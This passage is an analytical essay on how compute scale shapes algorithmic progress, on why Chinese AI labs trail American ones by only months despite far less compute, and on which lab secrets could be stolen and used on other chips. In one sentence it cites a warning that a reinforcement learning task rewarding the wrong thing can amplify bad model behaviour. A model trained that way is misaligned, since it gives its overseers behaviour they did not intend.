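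In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined how the benefits of algorithmic techniques depend on scale, to find out whether hardware controls can stop AI progress. They call a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only with more compute. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured each technique's compute-equivalent gain, where a value below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

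| Technique | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that labs could keep improving their models even if their compute stopped growing, but the combined gain of about 3.5 that they highlight applies only to the smaller model. The gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these numbers the "compute-independent" techniques help small models more than large ones. The two compute-dependent techniques went from harmful to almost neutral, which fits the classification but doesn't show that they ever become useful for training.

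The trend between the two sizes is weak evidence. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000, so the experiment mostly measured how quickly models learn at the start. A technique can speed up early learning without making much difference to the finished model.

### Techniques that help smaller training runs more

Larger experiments have also found gains that shrink with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with ten alternatives, some of which their inventors had described as twice as fast. Once they had carefully tuned every algorithm, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They knew of only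 one notable large model that used such an alternative, Moonshot's Kimi K2. If the speedup keeps shrinking as models grow, it is now small for both Chinese and American frontier labs.

Data filtering may follow the same pattern. Labs normally throw out most of the text they collect from the web because much of it is junk. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. Small models did best with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. Large models could even learn from documents with their words in random order.

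A lab short of compute therefore needs a good filter more than a lab with plenty does. But all labs are far from the point where filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on all of it could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations, which is 10,000 times the compute of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Chinese and American labs today are more likely to differ in how strictly they should filter than in whether they should filter at all.

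Data still matters a lot for any lab. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast website, September 2026) reports an experiment that combined publicly known training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. According to the article, data gains may be smaller for large models, which have more room for low-quality text.

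It also argues that a compute multiplier is the wrong way to value much of the work on models. As training runs grow, they fail in new ways, such as parameter updates becoming unstable or chips running out of memory. Many techniques make larger runs possible by preventing these failures, so they do little for a lab that can't assemble a large cluster. A Chinese lab about to move to a much larger cluster might value them more than an American lab that has already solved the same problems.

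### A tenfold gap at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation covers a much wider range of compute than the gap between current American and Chinese labs. Estimates of that gap range from a factor of 3.5 between leading labs, according to Parrack, to about 14 between the biggest sites, so a factor of ten is toward the high end.

For most known techniques, the gain changes little over a tenfold range of compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, provides the evidence closest to frontier conditions. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to study the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek also uses. They predicted that it would be more than seven times as efficient as an ordinary transformer at 10²² operations. To check, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters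 at a time. It slightly outperformed an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. Their fitted formula implies that the gain grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

The next table applies the measured trends to two labs whose compute differs by a factor of ten. It compares how much compute each lab would save by switching to the newer method. A value of 1 means the saving is proportionally the same for both.

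| Change of method | Basis of the estimate | Larger lab's gain ÷ smaller lab's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule (Gundlach and colleagues) | formula, from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations | 2.4 |
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | models up to 29 million parameters | 1.9 |
| Ordinary transformer to mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | models up to 28 billion parameters | 1.25 |
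| Transformer components since 2017 (Gundlach and colleagues) | models up to 29 million parameters | 1.1 |
| Newer optimizers (Wen and colleagues) | models up to 1.2 billion parameters | 0.9 |

These ratios are somewhat too low for the most scale-dependent techniques if labs use them to train better models rather than to save compute. For the transformer, the ratio would be 2.4 instead of 1.9.

Scale dependence and diminishing returns can cancel out. Suppose a technique has a gain of 3 at the smaller lab and 3.75 at the larger one, a ratio similar to that for mixture of experts. Under the logarithmic law, the larger lab's capability improves 20 percent more than the smaller lab's. But if improvement is measured as the reduction in loss, with the exponent of 0.093, the smaller lab improves about 4 percent more. For a technique as scale-dependent as the transformer, the larger lab gains much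 more by either measure. Chip supply therefore makes little difference to the value of an ordinary technique, but a rare major change of design is worth more to the lab with more chips.

Experiments on tiny models are a poor guide to the size of these effects at the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 million times as large as the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and a trend they measured could flatten or steepen long before that scale. Selection is also a problem, because every frontier lab already has the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and mixture of experts. Chinese labs lack the techniques that American labs keep secret, and outsiders don't know how the benefits of those techniques depend on scale.

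Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of techniques that are worth less to a lab with fewer chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with compute, because a model that almost never solves a task has few successes to learn from, though it concedes that nobody has measured this cleanly. Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning methods have different performance ceilings, and that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow initial improvement. A lab with few chips might rationally choose the method with the lower ceiling, and a secret recipe for the higher-ceiling method would then be of little use to it.

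Scale dependence also affects who can find a technique. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a technique that helps at full scale may look useless or even harmful in small tests. A Chinese lab may gain less than an American one from using such a technique and still find it worth stealing, because it lacks the chips to run the tests that would reveal the technique's value. In that case, the most valuable secret may be that an idea already in the public literature works at full scale.

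### Serving users

The effect is different for techniques that let each chip serve more users. Capability rises slowly with compute, but the number of requests a lab can answer rises in direct proportion to it. If a technique doubles the requests each chip can handle, a lab with six times as many chips as another can answer six times as many additional requests. The larger lab therefore gains more, as long as it has customers for the extra capacity.

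A lab that can't meet demand can have more to gain from an efficiency technique than one that can. Suppose a Chinese lab has 10,000 chips for serving and enough customers to occupy 20,000, while an American lab meets all its demand with 60,000. A technique that doubles output per chip lets the Chinese lab serve all its customers. It frees 30,000 of the American lab's chips, but that lab could have bought 30,000 more for $900 million, at $30,000 each. The Chinese lab may have no legal way to buy the 10,000 chips it was missing. Alternatively, the Chinese lab could serve the same customers with half its chips and use the other 5,000 for experiments, which would ease its shortage of research compute.

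Some techniques are useful almost entirely for serving models. Sanderson and colleagues review the original tests of multi-query attention, Shazeer's method for storing fewer keys and values. The method made almost no difference to training time, but on a translation task it cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12-fold speedup, with a slight loss of quality. By the usual definition of compute-equivalent gain, this technique is worth nothing. Dwarkesh likewise notes that its measurements of efficiency don't capture such savings. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on training compute therefore leave out some of the techniques most useful to a lab that is short of serving capacity.

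Saving memory can let a lab serve more users on the same hardware. A server with 520 gigabytes free for stored keys and values could hold 10 conversations of 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B's design, at 52 gigabytes each, and 74 with DeepSeek-V3's, at about 7 gigabytes each. Export limits on high-bandwidth memory make it hard for Chinese labs to solve a memory shortage by adding hardware. But the benefit of saving memory depends on the chip. The H20's memory is fast relative to its arithmetic, so a lab that serves its models on H20s may gain more from techniques that save arithmetic.

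Techniques that reduce the compute needed to serve a model also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers to practice on, which takes the same kind of computation as answering users. Labs can also reduce serving compute by training a smaller model on more data, though this takes more training compute. Dwarkesh says frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data, relative to their size, as would be best if only training compute mattered. A lab short of training compute can do less of this, so it needs more compute to serve each answer.

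Other savings come from fitting the software closely to a particular chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these savings have a limit, because a lab can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. The post's author guesses that such work can make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and that a threefold improvement may still be possible many months later. These figures are rough, since the author admits to having no experience training language models. But the limit still means that a lab can make up for missing chips in this way only once for each type of chip.

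The compute needed to serve an answer of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. The post attributes most of this fall to distillation, in which small models learn from ever better large ones. A lab with too few chips to train the best large model could still get much of this saving if it can distill someone else's.

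## How Chinese labs stay close with less compute

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View spent a week in 2026 visiting 14 AI and robotics organizations in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. They estimated that China had about an eighth of the AI compute of the United States but that its models were only six to eight months behind. They concluded that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. These laws relate a model's performance to its training compute and data. The Chinese version of their essay, 虎嗅网's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares the labs to Toyota, which undercut Detroit because expensive steel and scarce capital left it no choice.

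Every lab told the visitors that it was short of compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. A reporter in the same group saw this shortage as the main lesson of the trip. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* argues that the shortage is holding Chinese AI back, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. The two accounts are compatible, since a lab can use its chips well and still build worse models than it would with more.

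### What the estimate measures

The factor of four to seven can be roughly reconstructed from the essay's other figures. Azhar and Petrovic say that at the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier. If the Americans now have eight times as much as the Chinese, their compute grew eightfold in those two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. A Chinese lab that matches an American model from t years ago has then made up a factor of

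8 / 2.8^t

This number is 4 for a lag of eight months and 4.8 for a lag of six months. DeepSeek puts the lag at three to six months, and three months gives 6.2.

The essay also allows for the compute that Chinese companies use to serve customers. If that is half the total, the rest equals what American labs had for training in mid-2023, and the factor rises to about 7 or 8. But American companies now also use a lot of compute to serve customers, so deducting it only for China overstates Chinese labs' efficiency. The size of the Chinese serving load is also uncertain, since Azhar and Petrovic estimate it at about 300 trillion tokens a day, while the official Chinese figure for March 2026 was just over 140 trillion.

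The result is a residual, meaning whatever differences in compute don't account for. It includes good Chinese methods, but also borrowed methods, uncounted chips and any error in the estimated lag. The essay's prediction also assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant, which it doesn't in either country. Ho and colleagues estimate that it improves sixfold a year, or by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3 in six to eight months. The residual therefore compares today's Chinese methods with American methods from six to eight months ago, and the Chinese advantage over current American methods is much smaller.

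| US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Chinese efficiency ÷ US efficiency 6–8 months ago | Chinese efficiency ÷ US efficiency now |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Azhar and Petrovic) | 4.0–4.8 | 1.2–1.9 |
| 6 (Rhodium Group, for 2027) | 3.0–3.6 | 0.9–1.5 |
| 3.5 (Parrack, leading labs only) | 1.8–2.1 | 0.5–0.8 |

If the gap between leading labs is only 3.5-fold, Chinese methods are worse than current American ones, and Chinese labs stay close by using methods American labs already had. Even equal efficiency would be a big improvement on the fourfold disadvantage that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng estimated in July 2024.

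The lag is as uncertain as the compute gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, estimates it at eight months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says it has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, and argues from this that denying China compute can't preserve a lead. Benchmarks may overstate how good Chinese models are, because a lab can tune a model to do well on them. If the true lag is a year, the residual falls to 2.8.

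Some of the residual probably comes from the Chinese labs' own work. These labs compete fiercely but mostly publish their methods, so good techniques spread fast. Azhar and Petrovic found that Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group were using DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in their models within about a year. ByteDance, which has far more money and compute than the others, is the main exception to this openness.

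They also point to prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs 11 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token, though V4-Pro is comparable in some respects. Prices are a poor measure of efficiency because they include whatever profit a company can charge. Zhipu reports a gross margin of 50 percent, so it isn't simply selling at a loss, but serving a model at low cost doesn't show that the lab needed little compute to train it.

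Others doubt that Chinese labs have any advantage. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence of one in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2, and argues that each country quickly learns or steals most of the other's advances. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute.

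### Distillation

Distillation raises a lab's apparent efficiency because the usual accounting includes the compute for training the new model but not the compute for training the teacher model. A Chinese lab that trains on answers from an American model gets some of the benefit of American chips without owning them.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. Labs do often distill their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict.

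Sources also disagree about how much distillation contributes, and all of them may have an interest in the answer. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was relying on American models for something it couldn't quickly replace. But this is one anonymous account of one model,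 and it doesn't show how much worse GLM-5.5 would be without any distillation.

Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If users confirm this, it will be a good example of a lab using better design to make up for a shortage of compute. Distillation could still have helped, because the existing model might have been trained on the outputs of American ones.

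Distillation still takes compute, because a lab has to train the new model, although this takes much less training than its teacher needed. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about three trillion parameters, and the same person said that the new limits on rented compute could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Distillation and chips are therefore partly complements, since a lab that loses its rented chips can't make full use of a teacher's answers, however many it has collected.

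### Smuggled and rented chips

Uncounted chips also make a lab look more efficient than it is. If Azhar and Petrovic's estimate of an eighth leaves out smuggled chips, and these make up a third of the real Chinese total, China has 1.5 times as much compute as they estimate. The compute gap then shrinks from 8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the residual falls from 4–4.8 to 2.7–3.2.

Chips that got around export controls plausibly provide about a third of China's domestic compute. A researcher who tracks AI chips estimated that these chips, Chinese-made chips and legally imported chips each make up roughly a third, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Customs data also point to a large illegal trade. Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip exports, and the servers were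 so expensive that they were almost certainly for AI.

Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The decline could mean that enforcement improved or that smugglers got better at hiding shipments. Prices for restricted chips inside China have risen, which suggests that supply did fall, though growing demand would also raise prices.

Rented chips explain less of the residual, because Azhar and Petrovic already include data centers in Malaysia and Singapore. But renting helps explain how Chinese labs could train competitive models under the controls. The New York Times reported, according to The Business Times, that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The Commerce Department has since acted against such intermediaries. On November 23, 2026, it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed,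 a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, according to Rhodium Group.

### Following is cheaper than leading

Even without distillation or hidden chips, a lab needs less compute to reproduce a known result than the first lab needed to achieve it, because it knows the result is possible and can often read about the method. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls.

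*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a high estimate of how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected a 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

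At these rates, Chinese labs need no special efficiency to be six to eight months behind. If the required compute falls by a factor of k each year and American compute grows 2.8-fold, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute lags by

t = log 8 / (log k + log 2.8)

years. That is 6.5 months if k is 16 and about 5 months if k is 60. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, which they estimated for the most capable models of their time, it is nearly 9 months. The lag that puzzled Azhar and Petrovic is thus about what one would expect from any competent follower with China's chips.

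A critic objected that the high rate came from two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, which makes it easy for later models to match them with much less. When the author repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point.

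The critic still thought the method unreliable, with good reason. The rate for individual levels ranges from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also score higher because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. The data also leave out many closed models because no one outside the labs has good estimates of their training compute. Chinese labs most want to match those models, which are harder to catch up with the more efficient they are.

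Using these rates to explain the Chinese lag is also somewhat circular, because Chinese models helped set them. A DeepSeek model used the least compute of any model to reach the highest level in the data. If Chinese labs are unusually efficient, they raised the rate used to argue that their efficiency is ordinary. The estimates also include the effects of distillation, so the savings from distillation and from following other labs are not separate factors that can be multiplied together.

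Compute alone doesn't explain how close the models are. Catch-up progress, uncounted chips and distillation can plausibly explain the rest, but no one has measured how much of it, if any, comes from methods that only Chinese labs have.

### The tightening of November 2026

The new limits on rented compute offer a test of these explanations. Losing access to rented chips should set Chinese labs back if they stay close mainly because they have more chips than the official trade suggests, but it should matter less if they stay close mainly through better methods.

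The only evidence so far is company forecasts. On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). Lau said that both rented and self-built computing power were constrained, but that Tencent's computing was becoming much more efficient every year, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He gave no date for the new model. Hunyuan had averaged a major version every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), so even a delay of a few months would be noticeable.

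Tencent expected no such problem with serving customers. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the cloud business mostly runs existing models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Alibaba was less confident. Its AI and cloud revenue had grown 53 percent over the past year, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that cloud growth could slow to 30 to 45 percent before returning to 50 percent or more by 2028. He thought it too early to predict the effect on Alibaba's Qwen models. He said the company's own chips could already train very large models, but he expected production to increase only in 2027 or 2028.

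Moonshot depends more on foreign data centers. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Its newest model would then be six months old on average, instead of three. Moonshot would therefore fall another three months behind the American frontier, even if each new model were as close to it on release day as before.

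These statements are useful but not neutral, because a company with a late model has a reason to blame Washington and one that reports earnings has a reason to reassure investors. Z.AI's delay is also weak evidence about the new rule. EconoTimes attributes the delay to the latest restrictions, but GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule arrived. The Business Times attributes part of that delay to distillation safeguards and says only that the rule could cause further delays.

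Spending plans and prices suggest that companies take the rule seriously. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent is considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, 2026). TechNode reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are also redirecting part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services (*Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*, 2026). Asian data centers have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent from its end-of-October level, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes.

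Chinese chips can only partly replace foreign ones for training. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that practitioners at the Shanghai AI conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese chips can handle some serving but that frontier training needs the most advanced processors. Sun expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen over the next two years if American labs adopt stronger Nvidia chips. Sun thinks specialized AI companies such as Z.AI and Moonshot will suffer most, while DeepSeek may do better because it has worked on efficiency and already uses Huawei chips for some training.

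Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months, barely more than the six to eight months Azhar and Petrovic reported in the spring. Experts quoted by AFP thought the rule would hurt in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

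Rhodium Group estimates how tighter controls would affect compute rather than models. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on rented compute, stops smuggling and withdraws licenses for the H200. The compute gap in 2027 would be 12-fold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it would reach 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but fall to fivefold if it grows fast.

### What to expect in 2027

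If the compute gap doubles and nothing else changes, the lag formula implies that Chinese models fall another two to three months behind, at catch-up rates of 16-fold and sixfold a year. The three views about chip controls predict different departures from this benchmark, which helps in judging the results.

If scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive, the lag should grow by less than two to three months, or grow at first and then shrink. British inventors took one to three years to adapt their machines to Indian cotton, so only the simpler improvements would arrive by the end of 2027. There should also be detailed reports on how to train large models on Huawei's or Alibaba's chips, with techniques that labs using Nvidia chips don't need. This view would be less plausible if models trained on Chinese chips were far behind, or if labs with plenty of chips had also developed most of the Chinese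 labs' new techniques. A strong model trained on Chinese chips wouldn't prove the view right, because the chips themselves might have improved.

If Anthropic is right that fewer chips also mean fewer new techniques, the lag should grow by more than two to three months and keep growing. Anthropic thinks export controls could preserve an American lead of 12 to 24 months, according to the Chinese publisher's introduction to Azhar and Petrovic's essay. The effect on training should appear first, because models released in early 2027 will mostly use techniques from experiments in 2026. The effect of fewer discoveries would appear later, perhaps not until 2028. If Chinese labs lose much of their compute and their access to American models but are still only six to eight months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic's view will be hard to defend. If the lag grows by just two or three months, the loss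 of training compute alone could explain it, and the growth would be little evidence of an effect on research.

If scarcity makes stolen techniques more valuable, attempts to get American methods should increase, especially by labs that lose rented chips and can't replace them. If attempts don't increase even at those labs, the argument is much weaker. A rise in reported attempts would be ambiguous, though, because American companies and agencies are now looking harder for them. The lag is also a poor test, because successful theft would keep it small just as invention would. Published experiments that show where a lab's gains came from, and that other researchers can repeat, would help distinguish the two.

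The test may never fully take place. Existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses, and Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in December 2026 could lead to concessions. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely settle between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing. In that case the compute gap might grow only slightly, so a steady lag would not be evidence of Chinese ingenuity.

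American companies are restricting distillation while the government restricts chips, so a wider lag could come from either. Comparing labs would help separate the two. Moonshot relies on foreign data centers, while DeepSeek has more experience with Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls behind and DeepSeek doesn't, Moonshot's reliance on rented compute is probably the reason. If both slow down equally, the distillation safeguards become a more likely cause.

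A change of two or three months will also be hard to detect. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from two to eight months, so comparing one source's figure with a later figure from another could suggest that the lag had grown or shrunk when it hadn't. Repeated measurements by one organization, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, using the same tests would be more reliable.

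## What there is to steal and whether chip controls increase theft

Theft helps Chinese labs only if American labs are ahead partly because of techniques they keep secret. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer released figures on how the company's models have improved since 2023. Kaplan noted that "Labs rarely share this kind of data".

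### How much of the American lead is secret

Kaplan says algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

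A large Chinese company could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If 1,000 H100s take a month to perform 10²⁴ operations in practice, 100,000 take a month to perform 10²⁶. Huawei's campus at Horinger, with its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need about five weeks, provided its chips worked together as well as Nvidia's do. For a company with a site like that, the main obstacle to training a model as good as Claude may be a lack of know-how.

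Finding the methods costs far more than using them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $144 million, less than half a percent of a year's spending at that pace. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments Anthropic uses to decide what to put into the run. A thief who gets the results can skip those experiments, so Kaplan's figures raise the estimated value of secrets.

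Chip controls don't increase theft as much as they might seem to. Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The incentive to steal depends on how far Chinese labs are behind, and better methods can explain most of the growth in capability without explaining most of the gap between the US and China, because Chinese labs have been improving their methods too.

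That distance may be worth more than it used to be. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 2.4 times as much compute. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. If efficiency is also improving twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, it grows 36-fold a year, and the same lead is equivalent to having 6 times as much compute. This is only a rough indication, because METR measured capability rather than efficiency.

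Many of the valuable secrets probably concern reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting text before later training. Yet 机器之心 reports they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses and scored 127 and 149. Most of these gains must have come after pretraining. A lab with few chips may find such secrets hard to use, since the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with compute.

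Anthropic also has better models than the ones it sells. Its best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Until Anthropic releases the internal model, Chinese labs can't query it and so can't distill it. They can learn the methods behind it only through theft, leaks or their own research.

Anthropic's dealings with METR suggest how much the company values this information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in METR's assessment, including an analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the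 redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

The redactions show that Anthropic thinks rivals could use what METR saw. They don't show a particular fear of China, because "other AI developers" includes OpenAI and Google. Even a single number can be worth hiding. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the figure of 10²⁶ operations hurt the company competitively and that labs usually keep their training compute secret. A rival that knows a frontier model is possible with 10²⁶ operations can use its chips to develop better methods instead of saving them for a larger run.

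### What a thief could use on other chips

An algorithmic secret can be a bare idea, a tuned recipe, a dataset, training code or a record of what failed. These differ in how well they work on the chips a Chinese lab is likely to have, such as Huawei's Ascend series or older and weaker Nvidia chips.

Ideas are the easiest to move. A new way to compress a model's stored keys and values is mathematical, so it saves memory on any chip. The lab has to write its own software for it, but a strong engineering team can do that. For example, DeepSeek's method of overlapping calculation with communication worked on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware.

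Even an idea that works on any chip may bring a smaller gain to a lab with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new methods would have produced a model that the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. Davidson is asking whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips, but the example also applies to a thief with a third of its victim's compute, who would get a gain of 2.5 from methods that gave the victim a gain of 3.3.

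A recipe consists of settings such as the learning rate, the proportions of different kinds of data and the length of each training stage. Labs find these by trial and error, and the best values depend on the size of the model and the precision of its arithmetic. The H800 and H20 belong to the same generation as the H100, so a recipe for one should work on the others, though perhaps more slowly. The A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Huawei's chips lacked it until the Ascend 950 series. On an A100 or an earlier Ascend chip, a lab would have to run an 8-bit recipe in 16 bits and lose most of the intended speedup.

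Chips also differ in how they round and add numbers, and these differences can make a large training run unstable. A lab that moves a recipe to Huawei's chips may need many test runs to find out whether the recipe or the hardware is causing a problem.

Data works equally well on every chip. If better data accounts for most of the gains in efficiency, as Epoch AI's author suspects, it may be the most useful thing to steal. But it's bulky. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, fills 120 terabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill only one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. A thief could instead take the filtering software or the instructions for generating synthetic text, which are small files, but the lab receiving them would need its own compute to produce the data.

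Reinforcement learning tasks are more compact. Each one combines a problem, a simulated workplace where the model can act and a program that grades the result. Anthropic uses thousands of them, according to 机器之心. They depend little on the type of chip, and designing them takes a lot of skilled work. A thief would also copy any mistakes in them. Kaplan warns that if one task rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can amplify the resulting bad behavior.

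Training code is the hardest to reuse. Engineers write the most important parts for a particular chip, and even a new Nvidia generation can require a rewrite. For example, the second version of FlashAttention reached up to 73 percent of the A100's maximum speed but only about 35 percent of the H100's. Its developers had to redesign it to reach 75 percent on the H100. Huawei's chips don't run code written for Nvidia's CUDA software, so a lab would have to translate it first. AI models that write code are probably making translation easier, but the lab would still have to test the result on a large cluster.

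Stolen code can still teach a lab how a competitor solved a problem. Knowledge that engineers used to carry mostly in their heads is also becoming easier to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) warned a congressional commission that companies are now writing this knowledge down for AI agents to use, which puts it within reach of hackers. AI labs are among the heaviest users of these agents, so they are probably more exposed to this risk than most companies.

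### The value of knowing what failed

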